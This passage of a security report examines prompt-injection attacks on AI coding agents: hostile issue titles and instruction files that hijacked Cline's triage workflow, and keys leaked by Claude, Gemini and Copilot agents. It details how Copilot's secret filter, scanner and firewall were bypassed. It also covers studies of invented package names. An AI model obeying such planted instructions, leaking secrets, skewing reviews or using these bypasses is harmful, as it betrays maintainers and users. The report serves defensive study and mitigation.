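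The comparison with phishing also weakens the argument that there is nothing to fix, because browser makers warn users about known phishing sites even though browsers are supposed to display web pages. The makers of coding agents could have the harness ask the user for trust again when an instruction file appears or changes in a trusted folder. They could also have it ignore instruction files in Downloads, or prevent the model from changing the agent's own settings. None of these measures requires a model that can tell good instructions from bad. They would block attacks through instruction files in Downloads, but not attacks through a README.

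For now, Forever Security's researchers advise people not to start any agent in Downloads and to check their agents' settings for servers or addresses they didn't add. A user who discovers such a file should also get a new login token, because an attacker may already have the old one.

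## Issue titles and comments that hijack agents in build pipelines

The attack through the Downloads folder works only if a developer starts an agent in that folder, but in a build pipeline, a stranger can start the agent. Projects on GitHub usually let anyone with an account open an issue (a public bug report or feature request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). With GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, either event can start a workflow (a set of jobs that run on a CI runner). Many of these workflows now include an AI agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referenced Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referenced OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referenced Google's.

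A CI runner is probably the worst place for a hijacked agent. No one is watching for odd commands, and an attacker can try again by opening another issue. The job needs at least a key for the model and often a token for the repository. Other jobs in the same project may hold the credentials for publishing the software, which would let an attacker send code to everyone who installs the next version.

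### How an issue title could reach Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to analyse it and draft a first response. Later that month the security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could take over the workflow, a flaw he describes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The security company Aikido had publicly warned about this kind of misconfiguration on 4 December, 17 days before Cline introduced it.

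The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, and Claude had permission to run shell commands. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository, using a title written to look like an error message, with an instruction to install a package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The package's install script then ran on the runner before the model could inspect it.

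At this point an attacker would have controlled a job with little worth stealing. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change any code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. The publishing tokens belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version of Cline every night.

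However, the two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub Actions stores files such as downloaded libraries for later runs to reuse. Any workflow on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if its authors never set it up to do so and it has read-only access to the repository. Code running in the triage job could therefore leave tampered libraries for the nightly job to load.

A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project exceeds its storage allowance, so an attacker could force out the genuine entries and replace them. GitHub used to remove entries once a day, but in November 2025 it began removing them immediately, which made the attack much easier. Once the entries were replaced, the nightly job would run the attacker's code with access to three publishing tokens, one for npm and two for the stores that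 distribute Cline's editor extension.

These tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher released both the nightly and the regular extension. npm can tie a token to a single package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval. This approval offers little protection once a token leaks, because whoever holds the token can upload to the registry without using Cline's release process.

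### The unauthorised release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens and omitted the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

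At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) describes one change to the package, an added install script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. The Cline program itself was unchanged. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. The incident did not affect Cline's editor extension, for which the company had recently announced five million installs.

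Nobody has published a reliable count of the affected machines. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That figure doesn't measure installations, because security scanners also download packages and one company's build system may download the same one many times. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script evidently ran on some machines.

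Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low, telling The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that installing it doesn't start its background service. Cline likewise says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. But the attacker chose what to install, and the same install script could have fetched a remote-access program like the one in the poisoned axios release.

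### What remains unproven about the attack

Nobody has publicly confirmed how Cline's token was stolen, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out, though people usually describe one continuous attack from an issue title to the unauthorised release. The newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states as fact that a bug hunter came across Khan's public demonstration before Khan had announced the flaw, and used it to steal Cline's credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the triage agent and the cache, and first reports an actual intruder in its account of 17 February.

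| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make the triage agent run code | Khan did this in a copy of the repository, and Cline accepts the finding | Demonstrated |
| Someone tampered with the real cache | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a demonstration tool that Khan had released | Probable |
| The intruder got in through an issue | Khan calls this the most obvious path but says the entry point is unclear | Inferred |
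| The npm token leaked from the nightly job | The job held the token, and its failures preceded the release | Inferred |
| The same person tampered with the cache and published version 2.3.0 | Khan presumes so | Inferred |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a compromised npm token | Cline's post-mortem and security advisory | Confirmed by Cline |

The gaps matter more for counting real prompt injection attacks than for deciding what Cline should have changed, because Khan's test shows that the route was open for seven weeks.

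### Comment and Control

Cline had written its own workflow and given the agent generous permissions. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub had similar weaknesses. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. They called the attack "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that intruders use to direct hijacked machines. The attacker needs no such server, because the instructions arrive in a GitHub post and the agent publishes the stolen keys on GitHub.

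ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, copied the pull request's title into the prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools, and gave the agent every secret in the job's environment. Guan's title led the agent to post an Anthropic key and a GitHub token in a public comment, presented as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key after the researchers put instructions in an issue's title and comments.

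GitHub's Copilot agent was a harder target. A maintainer has to assign an issue to Copilot before it starts work, so Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display but the model reads. The maintainer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had also added three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them:

- A filter removed secrets from the shell's environment, but other processes on the same machine still had them, and the shell could read theirs.
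- A scanner checked outgoing changes for text that looked like a key, but it didn't recognise keys in encoded form.
- A firewall blocked most outside addresses but allowed GitHub itself, where the attacker could collect the result.

Anthropic paid Guan a reward of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and said that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan used, but he notes that another command reveals the same secrets. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and described the weakness as an architectural limitation.

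*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three published an advisory or gave the flaws a CVE number. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users who had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. These users could easily miss the problem, because tools that look for outdated software rely largely on published advisories.

His demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the project. The attack on Claude's reviewer therefore mainly threatens projects that have changed this setting or receive pull requests from people with more access. GitHub does not withhold secrets from workflows started by an issue. Any stranger could start Cline's triage job this way, and the job held an API key.

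### GitInject: the same attacks in real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows to measure whether attacks succeeded. Earlier benchmarks usually intercept an agent's commands and return invented results, so they can't reproduce a token that GitHub's own software has left on the runner's disk. For each run, GitInject creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, posts the attack and waits for the agent to finish. It then checks what happened in the repository and deletes it. Another language model judged whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers read every verdict.

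Researchers tested 11 attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, with five runs for each model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Each of the four products was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

The attacks' success depended heavily on where the hostile text appeared. A pull request can add an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`. The runner copies the proposed files to its disk before the review begins, and the harness then loads the instruction file as if it came from the project's owners. A stranger can therefore give instructions to the agent that will review their code. The figures below count the successful attacks on each model, excluding those that only ran up costs.

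| Model | Attacks in a pull request description or issue | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

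The researchers asked three Gemini models to reveal Google's API key, putting the same request in either the pull request's description or `GEMINI.md`. All three refused in every run when the request was in the description and complied in every run when it was in `GEMINI.md`. The key would not be exposed in a default setup, because the researchers had replaced Google's default trigger for the Gemini tests with one that gives outside pull requests access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

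Five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, and one that worked all five times could have a rate as low as 57%. They also reworded two of the attacks ten times each for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in the instruction file and none worked in the description, so the difference doesn't depend on one particular wording.

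Claude seems to have resisted hostile issues much better in GitInject than in Khan's test, although GitInject's triage workflow also let anyone start the agent and gave it unrestricted tools. GitInject didn't include Claude Opus 4.5, the model Khan used. Its issues also contained different instructions, which were to post a token or list the owner's private repositories. Khan's issue title contained an instruction to install a package, which coding agents routinely do. A model that refuses to publish a secret may still install a package whose script steals it.

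Another GitInject attack needed no secret. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a `CLAUDE.md` with a note that a different team reviewed that kind of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 left the flaw out of their reviews, but Claude reported it when the file was absent. If a project relies on such a review to merge code, its users receive the vulnerability in a properly signed release.

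Running the workflows for real also exposed a false alarm. In one attack, hostile text in a test log led Claude to attach an existing release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but from an outsider's account the workflow never started, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks for. Simulations more often made the opposite error and missed real attacks. Of 14 attacks that worked on real runners, the benchmark AgentDojo missed ten, and two other simulators missed all 14.

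Project files can be dangerous even before a model reads them. In April 2026 Google announced stricter rules for its Gemini CLI and the matching GitHub Action, in an advisory that appears in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Corgea's *Gemini CLI* says that earlier versions, when run with no person present, automatically trusted the folder they were working in and loaded settings from it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) says that a crafted settings file could run code on the host machine before the sandbox started, and scores the flaw 10 out of 10 on the newest severity scale and 7.8 on the older one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) says that CISA had recorded no exploitation by 24 June.

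### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model would follow any instruction the attacker writes.

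Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent to be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The main difference from Willison's version is the phrase "change state", which covers actions such as editing a file or deleting a record. That phrase fits the Cline case well because the most important step was writing to a cache, which didn't require any data to leave the triage job.

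Cline's triage agent broke both rules. It read strangers' issues, held an API key, and had a shell with network access. The publishing tokens were in another job, which loaded files that the triage job could replace, so someone who checked only the triage job would have found one modest secret and might have accepted the risk. To apply either rule properly, a project has to trace what the agent can write and include the secrets of every job that later uses it.

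The following table shows what each change would have done to the route that Khan describes.

| Change to Cline's setup | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to the code | None, because Cline already had this and it didn't cover the cache |
| No shell or file editing for the triage agent | Stops the attack at the start, because the agent can't run the install command |
| Only maintainers can start the agent | Also stops it at the start, but strangers' issues no longer get an automatic response |
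| No cache in the publishing jobs | Protects the publishing tokens, though the attacker can still steal the API key |
| A separate package and publisher for nightly versions | Limits the attacker to users of the nightly versions |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Leaves no token to use days later, but code inside the publishing job could still publish while the job runs |

Removing the agent's shell access stops the attack at the earliest point and barely limits its work, since it can sort issues without running programs. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. Any web-fetching tool would also have to be removed, because an agent can leak data through the addresses it requests. Rizwan compares the original setup to giving every GitHub user shell access. Cline has since removed its triage workflows and says any replacement will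 be read-only and have no shell.

### Separating the job that reads from the job that publishes

A job that reads strangers' text should not have publishing credentials, and the publishing job should not load anything that the reading job can change. For example, the triage job could choose one label from a fixed list, and a second job that doesn't use a model could attach it to the issue. A hijacked agent could then only choose the wrong label. Khan advises against using a cache for release builds because it saves only a few minutes. Cline has removed caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

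Some of the remaining measures take little effort. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto a runner leaves the repository token on the disk, where an agent can read it. A one-line setting turns this off. In GitInject's tests of nine attacks through pull requests, this setting alone reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six and didn't interfere with any of five legitimate review tasks. GitInject then also restricted the agent's tools and removed Markdown files, including the instruction files, before the review. Two attacks still worked, and the agent failed one legitimate task. One attack manipulated a review through the pull request's description, and the other ran up the project's bill by about $1.11 per hostile pull request.

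Ignoring pull requests from unknown authors stopped all nine attacks, but outside contributors then get no automatic review. The researchers warn that removing Markdown files won't be enough for long, because vendors keep adding other kinds of files that agents accept as instructions.

Cline also replaced its stored npm token with a system based on OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity between services. GitHub verifies the identity of the workflow run that publishes a release, and npm accepts the release without a permanent token. If Cline had used only this system in February, there would have been no old token for staff to overlook. Each release now carries a signed statement that links it to a workflow run and a version of the source code. Plate advises maintainers to disable publishing with traditional tokens as well, since a stolen one would otherwise still work. He advises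 users to be suspicious if a package's signed statements suddenly disappear.

None of this makes an agent's review trustworthy. A reviewer that has no secrets, reads a stranger's pull request and posts a verdict complies with the Rule of Two, but a planted `CLAUDE.md` can still make it overlook a flaw. When Isbarov and colleagues limited agents to giving advice, the agents could no longer merge code, but all four attacks on their judgement still produced misleading reviews. A project that uses such an agent still needs someone else to examine the code before it is merged.

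## How often models invent package names: the 2025 study and its 2026 replication

The attacks on build pipelines all required an agent to read hostile text, whereas slopsquatting relies on package names that the model invents. Its value to an attacker depends on how often models invent names and how predictable those names are. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in models answering questions and rarely in agents doing coding tasks.

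### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first systematic measurement of how often models invent package names. The study covered 16 models that ranked highly for writing code in January 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and 13 were open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder.

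About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. For the rest, the researchers collected descriptions of the most popular packages and had another model turn each into a programming task. Every model answered 19,200 prompts in Python, and 14 of them also answered 19,200 in JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

Import lines don't reliably show which packages code needs, because they name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. The Pillow package, for example, is imported as `PIL`. The researchers therefore took package names from install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They also asked the same model which packages its code required, as a developer might when a program won't run, and then which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as a hallucination if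 it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024. An invented name that someone had already registered by then would have passed as genuine, so the researchers call their rates a lower bound.

The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% for Python, while the smallest CodeLlama reached almost 36% for JavaScript.

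These percentages are shares of the packages mentioned, not of the programs that contain a false name. Most of the mentions also came from the follow-up questions, whereas a coding agent causes harm by running an install command. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was similar in Python install commands, where 52 of the 1,381 names (3.8%) were invented.

### Why repetition helps an attacker

If a model invented a different package name every time, an attacker would have little chance of registering one that anybody would later install. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

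Most invented names either never came back or came back every time. Of those that came back at least once, about 70% (43 out of 61) came back every time. An attacker can therefore rerun a prompt once or twice, discard the names that disappear, and expect most of the rest to appear for other people who ask the same question.

The study repeated each prompt unchanged, but real users won't use exactly the same words. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, may also have exaggerated the repetition. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, which makes the answers almost identical each time. If they kept that setting for the repetition test, people using a model at its normal temperature will see less repetition.

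Reducing randomness doesn't prevent hallucinated package names. When the researchers restricted models to their most probable tokens, the hallucination rate rose slightly. A false name is often the model's most probable answer, which is why it recurs. High temperatures also raise the rate, and at the maximum setting the open models produced more invented package names than real ones.

An attacker in 2024 also had to know which model the victims used, because 81% of the invented names were each unique to one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family mostly invented different names.

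### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026 the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt from each model. He published corrected results in November in the fourth version of his paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). He checked each package name against the live registries with two methods and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. He also compared the date a package appeared with the date the model named it, so a name someone registered afterwards still counts as a hallucination.

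| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The last column is lower because many answers mention no package. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

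DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is within the range of the commercial ones, so the large 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level. Churilov concludes that the new models are otherwise about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, but the results differ by language. JavaScript improved a great deal, from an average of 6.0% across the three OpenAI models of 2024 to 2.4% across the five models of 2026. Python, if anything, got slightly worse, going from 4.5% to 5.3%.

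However, the rates from the two years are only roughly comparable. Churilov read package names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low. Counting rules alone can change a rate by several points. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate of 24.7% for eight models. The rate would have been 32.3% if the study had counted standard-library modules, which come with Python, as invented packages.

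Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, with 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of them open to registration. The November version supersedes all three figures. Other writers repeated the earlier numbers. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a July post from the security vendor Secure.com, quotes the 127 and the 53.

The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted newer packages as invented. They also counted correct import lines as hallucinations whenever a module's name differed from its package's name. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions removed were import names of real packages. The list of shared names fell to 104. The earlier figure of 127 was a miscount, since the old method gives 139 on the stored data.

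The total of 53 came from adding two counts. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the npm names on the old list, and PyPI's security team counted 41 such names on PyPI but did not specify which ones. Many of the PyPI names have since dropped off the list, so nobody can tell how many of the remaining ones are available. Churilov has asked PyPI for the details and gives no new estimate.

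### The 104 shared names

All five models invented the same 88 package names for PyPI and the same 16 for npm. These shared names are a small part of the 2,282 different names in the data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models without knowing which model they use.

Not every shared name is available. Four of the npm names begin with the name of an organisation that controls everything published under it, and PyPI refuses certain names. Anyone with an email address can register the rest for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov's whole sweep cost about $1,160 in fees to the model providers, and an attacker who wanted only a few good names could spend less. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can use the same approach, monitoring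 the output of popular models and collecting the names that recur.

### Where the names come from

Most invented names aren't spelling mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many characters must be changed, added or removed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. For 13.4% it took one or two changes, and for almost half it took six or more. In Churilov's data, by contrast, 54 of the 104 shared names are a single character away from a registered package.

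Deleted packages seem to explain very few of the invented names, only 0.17% of those in Python, although Spracklen and colleagues expected them to be a common cause. Confusion between languages was more important, because 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

Models invent some package names by extending a real naming pattern too far. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded a package called `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, and on the next line a real one called `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Outsiders can't register the false name because someone else owns the `@opentelemetry` prefix. Churilov suggests that tutorials are another source of false names. If many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, models from different companies learn the same mistake. This would explain why different models invent the same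 names, but he hasn't tested it.

Models also invent more names when they know less about a subject. All 16 models in the 2024 study did worse on questions and packages that had become popular within the previous year. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 Trend Micro report, Park found that models invented names in clusters of two to four when a task called for several new libraries. The models appeared to combine familiar word fragments into plausible library names.

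Models also invent web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested models on Go, a language whose packages are usually identified by an address. More than half of the github.com addresses in the output did not exist, and the models tended to get the site right but the rest of the path wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that agents also invent the addresses of code repositories. Spracklen and colleagues consider the precise cause of these errors inside the models an open question.

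### Who registers the names

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent his list of shared names to PyPI and Socket. The next day he accidentally published it in his code repository, where it remained until 7 November. This mistake let him compare registrations of these names with registrations of the others, which nobody had published.

Within about six months, someone had registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but Churilov calculates that with groups this small he could have reliably detected only a large one, such as a rise from 1% to 10.5%.

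Researchers and companies sometimes reserve names to protect people, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so more could be malicious.

He also found at least 23 names that the models suggest and that had hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malicious code, and npm had replaced it with placeholders. It isn't clear how the attackers chose these names. They may have watched which names earlier models invented, or they may have picked mistakes that people commonly make with package names, which a model could also learn from people.

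None of this shows how many people installed packages with invented names. The 2024 study's best evidence on installation is an earlier experiment in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented. People downloaded it, and other software came to include it as a dependency.

### From a rate to a risk

A project uses many packages, so the chance of at least one invented name is higher than the 4% rate per mention. If ten mentions were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. In Churilov's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned roughly three packages for every four answers, so ten mentions correspond to about 13 answers.

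In most projects, though, the real figure is lower because mentions are not independent. A program may refer to the same package repeatedly. If all ten mentions were of one package, and the model got it either right or wrong every time, the probability would stay at 4%.

How often a model invents package names also depends on the project's subject. Suppose 90% of projects use familiar libraries, for which a model invents 1% of names, and 10% use obscure ones, for which it invents 31%. The average rate is 4%. With ten independent mentions per project, the probability of at least one invented name is about 10% in a familiar project and 98% in an obscure one. The average across projects is 18%, compared with 34% if every project had the same 4% rate. Someone who builds ordinary websites may never see an invented package, while someone working with a new and poorly documented technology could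 see them every day.

Some direct evidence suggests that the request matters more than the model. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many because they named software that doesn't exist. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in the results, and differences between models explained 15%.

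An invented name also does no harm by itself. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, to build a small web application. The program crashed, and the agent recommended installing a missing library, but no library of that name existed on PyPI. The installation failed and nothing harmful happened. An attack succeeds only if someone has registered the name with malicious code, the registry has not yet removed the package, and the agent or the developer installs it.

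Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of the first of these conditions. If models suggest the registered names about as often as the other invented ones, then 4% of 1.1% of all mentions, or about one in 2,300, would be of an invented name that someone registered within six months. Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have been malicious. But the estimate could be too low, because a competent attacker would choose the names that come up most often. A company with thousands of developers also generates many mentions.

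### Search, retrieval and agents

Models invent fewer names when the prompt gives them real ones to choose from. Spracklen and colleagues built a searchable collection of statements about what 20,000 popular Python packages are good for, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for a DeepSeek model and from 26.3% to 13.4% for a CodeLlama model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, retrieval reduced the eight models' average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

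Asking a model to check its own names was less effective. It lowered the rate of invented names to 13.0% for DeepSeek but only to 25.5% for CodeLlama, which tended to classify any name it was shown as valid. Further training on valid answers lowered DeepSeek's rate to 2.7%, below that of any commercial model at the time, but reduced the share of standard coding problems it solved from 51.4% to 25.3%.

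A coding agent can look up packages, and Park tested whether this reduces the number of names it invents. He first had 11 models without such tools write programs for 100 web-development tasks. He then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models had. Cursor, which he had connected to web search and up-to-date documentation, invented even fewer, though it occasionally used a JavaScript package name that didn't exist in Python.

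The reduction by half is weak evidence that the models have improved. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, and results selected for being bad usually look better the second time, even if nothing has improved. His prompts also demanded the newest libraries, and several asked for specific libraries that don't exist. In one such case, Codex listed five packages for the program, four of which were missing from PyPI. Park also counts at least one name as invented when it is the correct import name of a real monitoring library. Churilov later had to correct the same error in his own work.

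Lookups also have a limit that better experiments won't remove, because they only establish whether a package exists, and the attacker plans to create it. *PackMonitor* checks each name as the model writes it and aims to eliminate package hallucinations, but any method that relies on a registry's list will accept a malicious package once it is listed. Spracklen and colleagues dismiss simple filtering for this reason. A list of vetted packages would be safer, but it would need constant maintenance.

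### Small models on a developer's own computer

The low 2026 rates apply to large commercial models and one large open model. Many developers run much smaller models on their own machines for privacy or to save money. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters named 100,896 packages, of which 48% did not exist.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 Python requests. Their software checked each package the model named and had it try again if one looked false. The model failed both attempts on 0% to 5% of prompts for routine work such as data engineering, and on up to 73% of prompts written to lure it into using a doubtful package. These figures aren't directly comparable to Churilov's because they are shares of prompts after two attempts, while his are shares of package mentions.

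When the small model failed, the software passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from the same family. The larger model produced acceptable code in only 14 of 85 cases. Raj and Sahu therefore recommend using a model from a different family as the backup.

They also report that half of the packages their software flagged already existed on PyPI, and they describe these as squats or poor imitations of well-known projects. They don't establish this, because the software classified packages mainly by how many maintainers they listed and whether they linked to GitHub. Of about 90 flags for packages that exist, 36 were for `pil`, the import name of Pillow, which is easy to confuse with the package name. The finding shows that models recommend questionable packages that would pass a simple existence check, but not that attackers had registered them.

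### False names in the request

In the cases so far, the model invented the false names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this natural hallucination and distinguishes it from induced hallucination, in which the prompt asks for a package that doesn't exist and the model writes code for it anyway. The developer who wrote the prompt might have misremembered the name or copied it from an outdated tutorial.

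Dasu and colleagues found that, when given such requests, the 17 models wrote code for nonexistent npm packages an average of 94% of the time, compared with 87% for Rust packages and 63% for PyPI packages. Most responses gave no warning, and some included version numbers or usage options for the imaginary package. When the name was an obvious misspelling of a real package, the models went wrong only 14% of the time.

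Larger models were better at recognising mathematically impossible tasks but improved much less on false package names. The five largest still accepted 85% of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages, and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22. In Churilov's experiment, where the prompts were mostly ordinary questions, the same model invented only 4.8% of the packages it mentioned. A low rate of inventing names therefore offers little protection when the prompt already contains a false one. The benchmark included only open models, and commercial ones might do better.

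The prompt's wording also affected the results. Models accepted 64% of the impossible requests when the prompt presented them as examples for internal documentation, and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The researchers expect more trouble where software turns issue-tracker tickets into prompts, because such prompts sound like approved work. Agents also take package names from files other people wrote. An invented npm package, `react-codeshift`, spread this way through skill files.

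## An invented package that spread through agent skills: react-codeshift

On 14 January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, a package name nobody had published on npm. By then 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for coding agents to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces all of them to skill files a language model had written three months earlier.

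Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, had been looking for names like this since July 2025. JavaScript developers often start a tool with `npx`, a command that comes with npm. If the tool isn't installed, npx offers to download it from the registry and then runs it. Eriksen searched the scripts and README files of npm packages for npx commands and found that many of the packages in those commands did not exist. In December he extended the search to GitHub, where `react-codeshift` turned up in more than 200 repositories.

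### From one mistake to a standing instruction

The name resembles those of two real tools. `jscodeshift`, from Facebook, runs programs that rewrite JavaScript code, and `react-codemod` is a set of such rewrites for the React library. Eriksen concludes that a model merged the two names. He infers this from the form of the name and doesn't show the model's original output, but he does know that the name came from a commit (a recorded set of changes) made on 17 October 2025. In that single commit, someone added 47 generated skills to a public collection, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills contained the command. The command included file paths laid out like those of the real tools, so a reader would have had to look up the package to notice anything wrong.

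About 100 of the 237 repositories are forks that kept the file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and another person translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 is a major project. The figure therefore counts copies, and many of the people who made them may never have opened the file.

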